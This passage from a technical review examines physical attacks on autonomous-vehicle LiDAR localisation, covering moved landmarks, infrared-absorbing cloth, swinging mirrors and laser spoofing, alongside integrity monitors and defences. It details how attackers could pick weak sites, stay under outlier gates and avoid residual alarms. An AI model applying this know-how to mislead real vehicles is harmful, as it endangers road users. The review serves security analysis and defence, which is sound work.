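Moving six poles is enough only if they keep their spacing, so that all six fit the same false pose. If the attacker shifts them in different directions, they fit different poses, and the four unmoved poles become the largest agreeing set. The shift must also exceed the software's tolerance. If it is smaller, all ten poles stay in the agreeing set, and the unmoved ones reduce its effect, as in an ordinary average.

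Every landmark also has to count equally, and often they don't. A LiDAR measures a pole's direction with a roughly constant angular error, so the position error at right angles to the line of sight grows with distance. A pole at 20 m has four times the error of one at 5 m and gets a sixteenth of the weight in least squares. If one pole stands at 5 m and nine stand at 20 m in much the same direction, the near pole has 16/25, or 64%, of the weight. A method that gives each landmark one vote avoids this weakness but makes poorer use of accurate measurements.

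Finally, the count ignores the car's measurements of its own motion. Six poles that have all moved 3 m may win the vote, but the outlier gate on the finished pose would normally reject a sudden 3 m jump. The car would then track its position with its motion sensors alone. As the uncertainty in that position grew, the gate would widen and might eventually accept the false position if no other sensor contradicted it.

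The system built by Schaefer and colleagues combines the vote and the motion data in a particle filter, which tracks many candidate poses at once. For each detected pole, the filter multiplies a candidate's weight by a high value, a, if there is a mapped pole in the right place, or by a small constant, ε, if there is none. With six moved poles and four unmoved ones, the false pose gains on the true one by a factor of

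a⁶ε⁴ / a⁴ε⁶ = (a/ε)²

in each update. If a is 100 times ε, that is a factor of 10,000. The filter can only follow the false pose, however, if one of its candidates is already close to it, and the candidates spread out from the last estimate according to the measured motion.

### Where fewer landmarks are enough

With five landmarks in view, three moved ones form a majority, and with three in view, two are enough. Regular spacing can reduce the number further. Suppose the map shows a straight row of exactly ten identical lamp posts, 30 m apart. If the software places the car one spacing too far along the row, nine of the posts still line up with mapped ones. The true pose leads by only ten votes to nine, so one moved post can reverse the result. In general, if k of the ten poles already fit the false pose by chance, the condition becomes

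2m + h + f > 10 − k.

If the row continues beyond the car's view in both directions, all ten posts fit both poses, so the landmarks alone cannot separate them even without an attack. A car that has been tracking its position would still reject an error of 30 m, so lamp posts are mainly a problem when it has just started up or has lost its position. When posts are closer together, the false pose is harder to rule out because it is nearer to the expected one. On the city drive by Joerger and colleagues, the car passed two clusters of temporary delineator posts at roadworks. Its software struggled to track the posts in the first cluster. It extracted those in the second, but their close spacing could raise the risk of confusing them.

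*Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) shows that past motion can help in a related, camera-based case. In a sequence chosen because its images resembled other places on the map, a method that looked up each image separately repeatedly lost the correct region. A version that also used its accumulated position estimate stayed close to the true position. The test covers only one difficult sequence, so it does not show how often this would work.

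Another remedy is to make the street itself less regular. *The Urban Design and Policy Implications of Ubiquitous Robots and Navigation Safety* proposes planting roadside trees as a code. The LiDAR records a one at each planting site that has a tree and a zero at each that does not, and the last eight digits recorded identify one tree. If planners used all 256 combinations of eight digits, felling one tree would turn one valid sequence into another, so the paper proposes an error-correcting code.

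More landmarks do not always make a place safer. In simulations and an urban test, *On Robot Localization Safety for Fixed-Lag Smoothing* (2020) found that safety fell both when landmarks were too sparse to fix the position and when they were so dense that the software might confuse them.

### Accidents that resemble an attack

Schaefer and colleagues tested their system on recordings from a two-wheeled robot that made 27 trips around a university campus in Michigan over 15 months. In one session, localisation failed at a construction site. The software had earlier mapped the site's barrels as poles, and somebody had since moved them a few metres to the right, so the software matched poles to the wrong places on the map. This is the closest thing to a field test of an attack that moves landmarks, although nobody intended an attack.

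*Online Pole Segmentation on Range Images for Long-term LiDAR Localization* (2022) avoided the failure by discarding "poles" that were too wide, which kept the barrels out of the map. A movable object with the dimensions of a real pole would still pass this width check.

Localisation software can also mistake people for landmarks. Albrecht, Behre and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation on Robustness of Vehicle Localization Using Cameras and LiDAR*, tested a 12 m city bus whose software identified poles by their shape in LiDAR data. It sometimes mistook a standing pedestrian for a lamp post, often at road crossings, and the error became harmful once the person walked off. When they added camera images, the software classified 25% of the pole-like landmarks as pedestrians, vegetation or unknown objects. Not all of these were false landmarks, since a mapped tree is a valid one.

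They also altered the landmark data from eight drives. Deleting 40 to 80% of the detections at random left the matching score at 78 to 97% of its normal value, depending on the drive. Shifting the detections by 1 to 10 m reduced it to between 62 and 77%, and ignoring everything beyond 10 to 30 m reduced it to between 31 and 66%. Random deletion therefore lowered the score less than a common shift did, as expected from the vote count. The scores measure how well the landmarks matched the map, not how far each change moved the estimated position.

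### Raising an alarm when landmarks disagree

Even if the software cannot tell which landmarks are right, it may be able to detect that something is wrong. Integrity monitoring, which aviation developed for satellite navigation, estimates the chance that a position is dangerously wrong without the system noticing. Engineers call this event hazardously misleading information: the error exceeds an alert limit and no alarm goes off. Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2019), in *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, calculate its probability by adding up every combination of faults Hᵢ:

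P(HMI) = Σᵢ P(HMI | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ).

One kind of alarm, a residual test, takes the difference between each landmark's measurement and the estimate, divides it by the measurement's expected noise, squares the results and adds them up. For ten measurements of sideways position with 10 cm of noise each, the sum averages 9, and a threshold of 27.9 gives one false alarm in a thousand scans. If an attacker shifts six of the landmarks 50 cm in the same direction, the least-squares estimate moves by 30 cm, but the expected sum rises to 69 and the alarm goes off. If the attacker shifts all ten by 30 cm in that direction, the estimate also moves by 30 cm, but the sum does not change.

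Solution separation calculates the position from all the landmarks, then again without the suspect ones, and raises an alarm if the two results differ too much. In the same example, a single landmark that is wrong by 3 m moves the average by 30 cm. Leaving it out removes that error, so the two results differ by about 30 cm, whereas noise alone would make them differ by only about 1 cm.

A majority is therefore no longer enough for the attacker. Six moved poles out of ten may win a vote, but their positions still conflict with those of the other four. To avoid an alarm, the attacker would have to shift all ten or keep the error small. Duenas Arana and colleagues also compare the measurements with the position predicted from the car's motion, which can expose a sudden shift of all ten. But if a consensus method discards the four correct poles before the monitor runs, the monitor will find no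 conflict among the remaining six.

*When to Trust the BIM* (2026), a study of robots that locate themselves using building models, distinguishes detecting a fault from identifying it. When the data cannot distinguish between several explanations, its method corrects the pose only in the directions on which those explanations agree. Similarly, a car with six votes for one position and four for another could at least keep the part of the position that both groups support.

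### How far the safety figures apply to an attack

For each set of landmarks that might be faulty, Duenas Arana and colleagues look for the error most likely to exceed the alert limit undetected, which is also the error a well-informed attacker would choose. But they calculate the probability of each set as if faults were accidental, assuming that each landmark association fails about once in a thousand times, independently of the others. At that rate, the chance that four or more of ten landmarks fail together is about 2 in 10 billion. A monitor built to meet a limit of 1 in 10 million can therefore leave such cases out, although an attacker who deliberately moves six of the ten landmarks is certain to cause one.

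Even without an attack, monitors cannot always guarantee a safe position. *Quantifying Robot Localization Safety* (Abdul Hafez, Duenas Arana and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tests on a car driving across a university campus. The car located itself using lamp posts, tree trunks and corrected satellite positions, with a sideways alert limit of 0.5 m. The calculated risk stayed below 1 in 10 million 92% of the time with solution separation and 85% of the time with the residual test. In simulations with many measurements, though, the residual test gave the better guarantee.

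These methods certify that the system will notice a fault. Laconte and colleagues object that a very poor map can therefore count as safe if the software can easily tell that its position is wrong. An attacker who only wants to stop the car might just need to trigger an alarm.

### Adding landmarks to make a place safer

The same calculation can reveal weak stretches of road before a car uses them. *Localization safety validation for autonomous robots* (Arana, Hafez and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a planned route, using the worst combination of faults. Fewer visible landmarks generally mean more risk. When Duenas Arana and colleagues cut a LiDAR's range from 25 to 20 m in a place where tree trunks served as landmarks, the calculated risk rose significantly.

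*Landmark Augmentation for Mobile Robot Localization Safety* (Chen, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2021) used the calculation to decide where to add landmarks. In its simplest simulation, a robot drove 150 m past landmarks 5 m apart, with a 100 m gap in the middle. Eleven new landmarks brought the risk below 1 in 10 million along the whole path, but ten evenly spaced ones did not. Trying out positions for the whole path at once took about seven hours of computing, while a method that deals with each unsafe point as the robot reaches it took about three minutes.

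Chen and colleagues then tested the quicker method with a car on a campus in Chicago. With the three extra poles it recommended in place, the calculated risk stayed below the safety limit. The two drives differed slightly in speed, path and satellite reception, which also affect the risk, so the poles may not account for the whole improvement.

The extra poles were chosen to guard against rare, independent faults. They would also raise the number an attacker has to move to get a majority, but only by one for every two poles added. The simulation with ten and eleven landmarks suggests that where a street only just meets the limit, hiding a single pole may make position estimates there uncertifiable, even though every remaining pole is correct.

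## Can objects placed at the roadside displace a point-cloud position estimate?

An object beside the road can hide a surface that the software uses for matching, or add points to the laser scan where no surface exists. Researchers have tried both outdoors, one team with cloth that absorbs infrared light and another with a mirror, and each recorded errors of several metres. But in both tests the software worked out its position by comparing scans with earlier ones rather than with a stored map, so its errors could accumulate.

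### Hiding the regions a network relies on

Some black cloth absorbs more than 95% of a LiDAR's infrared pulse, so the sensor gets almost no echo from the cloth and none from whatever is behind it. *DisorientLiDAR*, by a team at Hunan University, uses this effect to attack learned registration. The targeted networks find distinctive features in two scans and pair them up. The software then finds the pose that minimises the same sum as in ICP, but with each pair weighted by the network's confidence in it. If a few pairs have most of the weight, hiding their features forces the software to rely on poorer pairs.

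The team assumed an attacker who knows the car's route and has a copy of the car's network. They ran the network on scans of the road, ranked the pairs by confidence and marked the regions around the highest-ranked points. They left out regions that a person could not reach or that lay in the car's path.

The ranking differed between the three networks the researchers tested. HRegNet aligns two scans in three stages, and errors in the first stage carry over into the other two, so they ranked the 256 pairs of the first stage. D3Feat passes the 250 points it scores as most distinctive to RANSAC, and most of its high-scoring points lie in a few places. GeoTransformer matches small patches instead of selected points. It calculates a pose from each patch and keeps the pose that fits the most pairs, so a patch's rank depends on how many other pairs fit the pose calculated from it.

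The networks rely on different places, so an attacker would have to prepare each site separately for each network. Nagata and colleagues' vulnerability score for laser spoofing should depend less on the software, since they assume that each point has a similar influence in most scan-matching methods.

The Hunan team first tested the idea on KITTI, a set of driving recordings made in Germany with a 64-beam LiDAR. They simulated cloths with sides of 0.3 to 3 m, placed in 1 to 10 regions, by deleting the points the cloths would have hidden. For comparison, they also hid random regions and the lowest-ranked ones. They counted an alignment of two scans as correct if it was within 0.3 m and 0.5° of the truth.

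| Network | Correct alignments, before and at worst | Mean position error | Mean rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRegNet | 66.3% to 52.6% | 0.32–0.40 m, no clear trend | 2.5–3.3°, no clear trend |
| D3Feat | 72.9% to 56.9% | 0.10 m to 0.54 m | 0.4° to 2.4° |
| GeoTransformer | 94.4% to 78.9% | 0.07 m to 0.68 m | 0.2° to 4.8° |

Hiding the top-ranked regions did more harm than either alternative. At worst it raised the share of failed alignments by 14 to 16 percentage points in all three networks, although HRegNet already failed on a third of the pairs with nothing hidden. GeoTransformer was the hardest to disrupt and became vulnerable only when many large regions were hidden. Ten square cloths with 3 m sides have a total area of 90 m², a large physical change.

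The ranking is an imperfect measure of how much each region influences alignment. Hiding HRegNet's lowest-ranked regions improved its alignments, and its highest- and lowest-ranked regions overlapped. With D3Feat, hiding the lowest-ranked regions harmed alignment more than hiding random ones.

The mean errors also don't show that most alignments survived the attack while a minority failed badly. Every correct GeoTransformer alignment is within 0.3 m of the truth, so if 79% are correct and the mean error is 0.68 m, the failed alignments must be wrong by more than 2 m on average. These failures are enough to ruin odometry, and some of the estimated routes ended up pointing almost the opposite way. A system that checks each match against the car's predicted pose would have a good chance of rejecting errors this large.

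Random losses usually do much less harm. *TreeLoc++* (2026) locates a LiDAR in a forest by its tree trunks. Randomly deleting half the trees from its input raised the position error by only 1 to 2 cm, although it also made the software somewhat worse at initially finding the right part of the map.

### From deleted points to cloth beside the road

The KITTI tests aligned pairs of scans, whereas Autoware matches scans to a stored map with NDT. According to *DisorientLiDAR*, driving platforms did not yet use learned registration for localisation, so the team tested Autoware separately. They removed six regions from scans that a vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR had recorded at a crossroads. The first match differed from the result with intact scans by 0.28 m and 1.82°. The vehicle then drove some distance without matching scans, and the second match was off by 0.5 m and 2.87°. After the vehicle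 left the crossroads, satellite positioning gradually brought the estimate back to the correct path.

The first error is just inside the 0.29 m limit for a narrow local road and the second is outside it, but both are below the 0.74 m limit for a motorway. Both are total errors, so the sideways part may be smaller. The gap between the matches may have contributed to the second error, because a car that relies on its motion sensors with a heading error of 1.82° drifts 32 cm sideways for every 10 m it drives.

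For the road test, the team first drove the route and searched the recording for a pair of scans where hiding very little would cause an error of more than 2 m or 15°. They then hung cloth beside the road and drove past with a 16-beam LiDAR. They did not retrain the networks, which had been trained on the 64-beam KITTI data, and gave them no satellite positions, to imitate a street without reception.

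At the chosen spot, hiding a single region raised GeoTransformer's error from 0.13 m to 5.95 m. The network placed both scans at nearly the same position even though the vehicle had moved between them, so the error was probably close to the distance driven. Wheel sensor readings would conflict with an estimate that the car had not moved. HRegNet's error rose from 1.1 m to 2.3 m, but its estimated route was badly distorted even before the attack because a 16-beam scan has too few points for HRegNet.

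The 5.95 m error is a physical result, but it comes from one pair of scans that the team selected for its weakness. It shows what can happen at a vulnerable location, but gives little evidence of how common such locations are. For networks like GeoTransformer, the team writes that hiding many regions "is too noticeable", and that with only a few "it is hard to achieve the attack goal".

### Ghost points from a moving mirror

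A flat mirror deflects a laser pulse towards some other object, and the echo returns by the same route. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object,

in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror is 5 m away and the pulse then hits a wall 7 m from the mirror, the scan shows a wall 12 m away, behind the mirror. Points of this kind are called ghost points. Since they come from the sensor's own pulses, a sensor that rejects foreign laser light still accepts them.

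In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) attacked perception with ghost points. Their roadside mirror reflected the LiDAR's pulses back onto the approaching car, which was running Autoware, and the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist.

A roadside mirror has to move to shift a car's position estimate. The image of a fixed wall in a fixed mirror stays in one place, as a real wall behind the mirror would, so it agrees with the car's true motion when the software compares successive scans. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a mirror that swung from side to side, making the ghost points move between scans independently of the car. Scan matching assumes that the surroundings stand still, so it attributes part of this movement to the car.

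Ghost points must move only slightly between two scans, because the outlier gate checks each point and discards those that jump too far. Turning a mirror swings the reflected image through twice the angle, so a one-degree turn moves a ghost point 20 m from the mirror by about 70 cm. Points farther from the mirror move more, so they are the first to fall outside the gate.

A mirror that swings back and forth should push the estimate one way and then the other. The two errors probably fail to cancel because the vehicle is moving, so each swing reflects different surroundings from a different distance.

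### Adding points does more harm than hiding them

Nagata and colleagues first simulated the attack on real scans from a known route, removing the points that a 1.8 by 0.9 m mirror would block and adding the ghost points it would create. They used a computer search to find where the mirror would hide and add the largest share of points over many consecutive scans. They tested the attack on KISS-ICP, which uses only LiDAR, and on two SLAM programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, which also use inertial data.

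| Mean position error in simulation | KISS-ICP | FAST-LIO2 | GLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror | 0.06 m | 0.20 m | 0.21 m |
| Mirror in a random place | 0.43 m | 0.43 m | 0.55 m |
| Mirror in the chosen place | 3.31 m | 2.29 m | 2.90 m |
| Chosen place, hidden points only | 0.19 m | 0.24 m | 0.13 m |
| Chosen place, ghost points only | 3.26 m | 2.24 m | 2.29 m |

The last two rows show the mirror's two effects separately. Hiding points raised the error by 12 cm for KISS-ICP and 4 cm for FAST-LIO2, while GLIM was slightly more accurate than with no mirror. Ghost points alone caused errors of over 2 m in all three programs. The small effect of hiding points agrees with the example of the ten measurements, in which deletion added no bias.

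The cloth experiments seem to contradict this, since hiding a single region caused an error of almost 6 m. The difference is probably in how many points the software depends on. A learned network may calculate its pose from a few confidently matched pairs of points, and losing them can make the whole alignment fail. Programs like KISS-ICP use points from all over the scan, as does Autoware's NDT, whose error reached only half a metre with six regions missing.

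Missing points can affect perception more than localisation. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used materials that a LiDAR measures poorly to create false shadows in the scan. Real objects also cast such shadows, so an object detector can report a car where there is only a gap. Localisation by scan matching adds up the disagreements of the points that are present, so a gap contributes nothing to the sum.

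### From a wheelchair to a car

For the outdoor test, Nagata and colleagues mounted a recent automotive LiDAR on an electric wheelchair and drove it along a fixed course past a full-length household mirror. They swung the mirror by hand because the wind made their motorised version unstable. The position error was 6.03 m for KISS-ICP, 4.77 m for GLIM and 3.46 m for FAST-LIO2. The sensor marks its pulses to distinguish its own echoes from injected light, which it rejects. As expected, this gave no protection against the mirror.

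These errors are larger than those in the simulation, which Nagata and colleagues attribute mainly to the sensor. Its resolution is finer than the simulated sensor's, so more of its beams hit the mirror from a distance. It also covers only 120° from side to side, compared with 180° in the simulation, so the ghost points make up a larger share of each scan. The same mirror would affect a smaller share of the points for a car whose LiDARs cover the full circle, because they would also scan the real surroundings on its other sides.

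Speed probably matters as well. A vehicle at walking pace, about 5 km/h, takes ten times as long to pass a mirror as a car at 50 km/h, so the ghost points appear in ten times as many scans. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against stationary mirrors by simulating a car passing one on a straight road. The phantom image appeared in 5 to 8 scans at 20 km/h, in 4 or 5 at 30 km/h, and in only 3 on some drives at 35 km/h.

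The mirror must also be close to the route. In the *MirrorDrift* simulation, the position error shrank as the mirror's nearest distance to the route grew from 1.5 to 4 m, and beyond 3 m the chosen position lost most of its advantage over a random one. Nagata and colleagues consider such short distances realistic on narrow roads. They assume the attacker knows the route in advance, which is plausible for a delivery robot or a shuttle bus but less so for a private car or a taxi.

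The wheelchair's software had no other way to correct its position. The three programs did not receive the corrected satellite positioning data used for the reference path. The experiment also measured the error in the position estimate, not the path a vehicle steering by it would have taken.

### How large a change is one mirror?

The mirror used outdoors measured 1.6 by 0.8 m, an area of 1.3 m². Adding this single object is a small physical change, since every building, pole and kerb stays where it was. It is not very discreet, however, because somebody has to keep it moving beside the road.

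The change in the scan is much larger. Seen face-on from 1.5 m, a mirror 0.9 m wide spans 33°. That is 19% of a 180° scan or 9% of a full circle, both within the 7 to 23% range of the urban resilience figures. From 10 m, the same mirror spans only 5°. These angles only roughly indicate the share of points the mirror can alter, because it may not cover the full height of the scan and some of its reflections never return to the sensor.

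Ghost points can make up a larger share of the scan after the software thins it. Many programs divide space into cubes and keep one point, or an average, for each. This merges the dense points on nearby surfaces but leaves distant, scattered ones almost untouched, and ghost points often appear far behind the mirror. Nagata and colleagues measured the hidden and added points after thinning because the software matches the thinned cloud.

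*MirrorDrift* therefore shows that an attacker can displace the position estimate without altering much of the street, but not that a small change in the scan is enough. The mirror worked when it was close enough to alter a substantial part of the view over many scans, and its effect faded with distance as the number of ghost points fell.

The cloth results are harder to classify because the amount of change needed varied. At the weak spot on the road, GeoTransformer failed completely when one region was hidden, which was a small change to both the street and the scan. On the KITTI recordings, it failed more often only when the attack removed many large regions.

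### What a stored map changes

SLAM programs have no independent record of the street. They add ghost points to the map they are building, so ghost points in later scans have nearby points to match. A map made before the attack contains no ghost points.

Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, examined how this affects NDT in Autoware. The software ignores any point in a new scan that has no mapped surface nearby, so even a large number of false points in the middle of an empty road has no effect. It would probably ignore many of a mirror's ghost points too, because they appear behind the mirror, where the map often shows open ground or nothing. The mirror would then mainly hide points, which did little harm in the simulations. Nagata and colleagues did not test this case, and a mirror could still put some ghost points near mapped surfaces.

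False points influence NDT if they resemble a mapped wall or pole and gradually move away from it. Tanaka and colleagues simulated this in four scenes with a car waiting at traffic lights. The simulation had perfect inertial and speed data, and the software averaged the points in each 3 m cube of a scan into one point before matching.

| Scene | What moved | Share of points altered | Largest error with motion sensors |
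|---|---|---|---|
| City centre with tall buildings | Wall, 40 by 15 m | 12% | 7.0 m |
| Street with low buildings | Wall, 40 by 4.5 m | 9% | 7.1 m |
| Country road with a cottage | Wall, 10 by 2 m | 1.6% | 12.3 m |
| Country road with two poles | Two poles, 6 m high | 2.0% | 8.7 m |

On the country roads, moving five or six points out of about 300 was enough. This is far below the mean resilience of real maps, but it fits the same reasoning. The errors were mostly along the road, and on an open road very few surfaces fix a car's position in that direction. The false points also moved a little at a time, so the gate moved with them.

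To carry out this attack with real objects, an attacker would have to slide a wall or two tall poles along the street while a car scanned them with its LiDAR. Tanaka and colleagues concede that this may be impractical. They consider laser spoofing, which alters the scan directly, a more feasible way to produce the same points.

Such an attack can be easier when nearby surfaces are hidden from the car. In one test, a building next to the two poles kept the estimate close to the true position. When a parked lorry hid the building, the error reached 8.8 m, almost the same as in the scene without the building. An attacker might therefore need to add fewer false points where ordinary traffic already blocks the view.

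A car with a stored map may still not recover its position after an attack. Tanaka and colleagues warn that once the error is large, NDT's estimate can stay wrong after the false points disappear, because each search starts from the previous estimate. The vehicle at the Hunan team's crossroads did recover, but it was only half a metre off and had satellite positioning to correct the error.

### Exposing cloth and mirrors

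The cloth's main weakness is that a camera can see it. *DisorientLiDAR* proposes projecting the camera image onto the point cloud and looking for places where the camera shows an object but the LiDAR returns few or no points. It also proposes a network that recognises ordinary roadside objects, such as trees and signs, and flags anything unfamiliar. In darkness or glare, a thermal camera or radar could replace the ordinary camera. The team did not test these checks.

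False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty, since ordinary streets also contain surfaces that a LiDAR measures poorly. A wet road or a pane of glass can deflect the pulse, and dark paint can absorb much of it. At ten scans a second, a check that is wrong once in 10,000 scans raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Requiring the gap to persist over several scans would help, and so would comparing it with the stored map. A lorry in front of a mapped wall still returns echoes, whereas the absorbing cloth returns hardly any where the map predicts them.

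The Hunan team tested adversarial training, which means training a network further on examples of the attack. After training on 1,000 altered samples, HRegNet and D3Feat aligned almost as many scans correctly as before the attack, and GeoTransformer came close to its original accuracy after 200. The training and test attacks used the same number and size of hidden regions, so the result does not show how well the networks would align scans if either changed.

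Mirrors require different checks. Nagata and colleagues recommend using several LiDARs, or adding sensors that mirrors affect less, such as satellite receivers and wheel sensors. Tanaka and colleagues suggest dividing each scan into parts, matching each part separately and comparing the resulting poses. A mirror or a false wall alters only some of the parts, so their poses should differ from the rest. This works best where every part contains enough structure to determine a position, which an open road with two poles does not provide.

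A filter developed by Bouferroum and colleagues can also remove the ghost points before matching. Because a mirror is opaque, the pulse cannot have directly reached a point if a flat surface stands between it and the sensor. The filter also checks whether the suspect points are unusually dark, because light loses energy at each of its two reflections from the mirror. On nine recordings of real stationary mirrors, it removed 96% of the phantom vehicle's points, and 98% of the points it removed were false. It averaged 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor.

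This filter covers only flat, stationary mirrors. Bouferroum and colleagues write that moving ones would require changes to its model of how reflections behave over time. The filter also uses the car's pose estimate to track where a suspected mirror stood in earlier scans, and that estimate may be wrong during an attack on localisation. If a filter worked as well against a moving mirror, the attack could only hide the points behind the mirror, which added at most 12 cm of error to the SLAM programs' position estimates.

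## Can a laser alter the scan without altering the street?

A laser beside the road can overwrite about 80° of a LiDAR scan while changing almost nothing physical in the street. In an outdoor test, this kind of attack shifted position estimates by 2.8 to 8.4 m. The software tested relied on LiDAR alone, and the sensor was an older model that lacked the protections of newer ones.

### How false echoes enter a scan

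A LiDAR converts the delay t of each echo into a distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, but it cannot identify the source of the light. If a strong false pulse arrives, the LiDAR records a point at the distance that matches the pulse's arrival time. Changing that time by ten nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 m. The attacker controls only the distance, because the LiDAR places each point in the direction in which it was firing.

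Injection spoofing creates false surfaces. To put points at chosen distances, the attacker has to know when the LiDAR will fire next, which requires a predictable firing pattern. Removal spoofing doesn't need this timing. It floods the receiver with pulses that mask the real echoes, and each affected measurement shows a random distance. The real surfaces disappear from the scan, but a cloud of false points usually replaces them.

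Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied injection and removal attacks on nine LiDARs. Most earlier research used a single model, the Velodyne VLP-16, and injected about 200 points at most. With better equipment, Sato's team injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's scans, across more than 80°. Removal displaced 78% of the points across 86°. The Livox Horizon's view is only 82° wide, so one laser can affect almost all of it.

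Individual false points were typically about 10 cm from where the attackers wanted them within a scan, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. Errors of this size hardly matter when trying to make a car detect an obstacle, but they do matter when trying to shift a position estimate gently enough to stay inside an outlier gate.

### Early attacks on scan matching

In *Adversarial Scan Attack against Scan Matching Algorithm for Pose Estimation*, Yoshida, Hojo and Fujino (2022) simulated a robot in a corridor. Its 2D LiDAR measured distances in a single horizontal plane, across 180°. They assumed the attacker knew each scan in advance and could change any distance within part of the view. They then searched for changes that made a false movement fit the data better than the true one. When they altered 100° of the view, both ICP and NDT estimated that the robot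 had moved 2.3 m instead of 4.6 m, almost exactly the error they had aimed for.

The estimate moved closer to the attacker's target as the altered share of the view grew, which the resilience calculation predicts. The wall facing the robot had the most influence because it fixed the position along the corridor. When the attacker could alter only 50° on one side, NDT's estimate still followed the false movement, but ICP's fell short of it.

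Yoshida and colleagues then gave both algorithms a perfect measurement of the robot's motion as their initial guess. NDT found the true movement if the attacker altered less than about 80°, and it resisted the one-sided attack completely. ICP did no better than before. ICP uses the guess only as a starting point, so it still moved to the pose with the smallest mismatch, which the attack had shifted.

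*Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (Fukunaga and Sugawara, 2024) studied a weaker attacker, who can add false points but not choose their distances. Fukunaga and Sugawara measured outdoors how many points a laser could add from 5 to 40 m away. Their fitted curve gives fewer than 70 per scan, falling exponentially with distance. They then added false points at this rate to a simulated drive. The simulated LiDAR measured 1,200 directions on each of 16 levels, so the false points affected well under 1% of its measurements.

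The attack mainly affected height. After an attack over 5 m of driving, the map showed a 5° downhill road as mostly flat, and after 40 m it showed the road going uphill. The SLAM program had little data for estimating height, because it removed road points before matching and there are few points in the sky.

The car's estimated position also drifted 5 m to the right over about 125 m, mostly after the attack had ended. Fukunaga and Sugawara think the distorted map biased each later match slightly and the errors added up. Later papers, including *SLAMSpoof*, cite their study as evidence that random spoofing has little effect on horizontal position, which is true of the map but not of the car's estimated position. The drift is an exception to the rule that an attacker must change a large share of the scan, but it is weakly supported because it comes from one simulated scene, with no stored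 map to correct it and no other sensor. A simple tilt sensor would reveal the false slope.

In *A 3D Point Attacker for LiDAR-Based Localization*, Yi, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose the false points more carefully, basing them on the features that localisation software uses. They tested the attack on the KITTI recordings.

### Finding the weakest direction

*SLAMSpoof* looks for places where one laser can affect most of the points that matter. Nagata and colleagues start from the Hessian of scan matching, a matrix that describes how quickly the mismatch grows as the pose moves away from the best fit. Let eᵢ be the distance between point i and the reference surface it matches, and let Jᵢ be a row of six numbers that give the rate at which eᵢ changes for each component of the pose. The Hessian is then approximately

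G = Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Jᵢ.

The weakest direction is the one in which the mismatch grows most slowly, so a small disturbance can move the estimate a long way along it. This direction is the eigenvector of G with the smallest eigenvalue.

Suppose a scan has 100 points, 90 on walls beside the road and 10 on a building that faces the car. For position alone, G is 90 sideways and 10 lengthways, so lengthways is the weakest direction. The effect of an attack that removes 10% of the points depends on which points it removes. Removing ten wall points lowers the sideways value to 80, which changes very little, but removing the ten points on the building lowers the lengthways value to zero, and nothing in the scan then fixes the car's position along the road.

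The point score measures this difference. If v is the weakest direction of the whole match and uᵢ is the direction that point i constrains most strongly, the score is

sᵢ = |v · uᵢ|.

It is 1 for the points on the building and 0 for those on the walls. The version here comes from the paper's algorithm and fits the accompanying explanation. The paper's main text reverses the roles, combining the strongest direction of the match with the weakest direction of each point.

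A high-scoring point is useful to an attacker only if the laser can affect it together with the others. Nagata and colleagues therefore divide the view into 72 sectors of 5°, add up the point scores in each and calculate a frame score for the whole scan:

F = Σₖ Sₖ (8 − dₖ).

Here Sₖ is the total for sector k and dₖ is its distance, in sectors, from the highest-scoring sector. Sectors within 40° of that one raise the frame score, F, and those further away lower it. If the point scores add up to 100, F is 800 when they are all in one sector and −1,000 when they are spread evenly around the full circle. A higher score means a more vulnerable place.

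The frame score has three weaknesses as a safety measure. It scales with the number of points, so if a sensor records twice as many points on the same surfaces, a score of −600 becomes −1,200 and the place appears safer. It reflects only the weakest direction, which on many roads is lengthways, although sideways errors are more dangerous. The weakest direction can also depend on where the software puts the origin of the vehicle's coordinates, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues showed for other measures of this kind.

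### How well the score predicts errors

Nagata and colleagues simulated 16 laser positions along a route, with ten runs for each. They attacked KISS-ICP and A-LOAM, which match each scan to recent ones, and hdl_localization, which uses NDT and a stored map. The injection attack added a false wall across 80° of the view, and the removal attack replaced the points in the same range with random noise.

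| Frame score | Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −6,000 | Removal | 0.19 m | 0.15 m | 0.28 m |
| | Injection | 0.62 m | 0.12 m | 0.33 m |
| −6,000 to −3,000 | Removal | 0.21 m | 0.15 m | 0.31 m |
| | Injection | 0.95 m | 0.09 m | 0.39 m |
| −3,000 to −1,000 | Removal | 0.26 m | 0.32 m | 0.31 m |
| | Injection | 7.73 m | 0.36 m | 0.35 m |
| Above −1,000 | Removal | 8.80 m | 2.61 m | 3.76 m |
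| | Injection | 16.74 m | 4.09 m | 2.95 m |

In most cases the error stayed below 0.4 m where the surroundings constrained the match well, and rose to several metres where the score exceeded −1,000. The exception was KISS-ICP under injection, whose error was already 0.6 to 0.9 m at the best-constrained places and reached 7.7 m in the next group. The paper nevertheless describes errors at scores below −1,000 as low for every program. Several of the other errors are close to or above the 0.29 m limit for a local road, but the table includes no attack-free runs for comparison, so ordinary drift may account for part of them.

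The errors also varied widely among the vulnerable places. For hdl_localization under removal, the average error was 3.76 m with a spread of 6 m, so some attacks must have caused errors far larger than the average and others much smaller ones.

Nagata and colleagues also simulated removal without the noise, as if the software had filtered out all the false points. At the most vulnerable places, KISS-ICP's error fell from 8.8 to 1.3 m and hdl_localization's from 3.8 to 1.8 m, while A-LOAM's error rose slightly, from 2.6 to 3.1 m. For two of the three programs, the false points did more harm than the loss of the real ones, as with the moving mirror. Filtering out noise before matching should help these two programs, but it cannot restore the missing surfaces.

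### From chosen sites to an outdoor test

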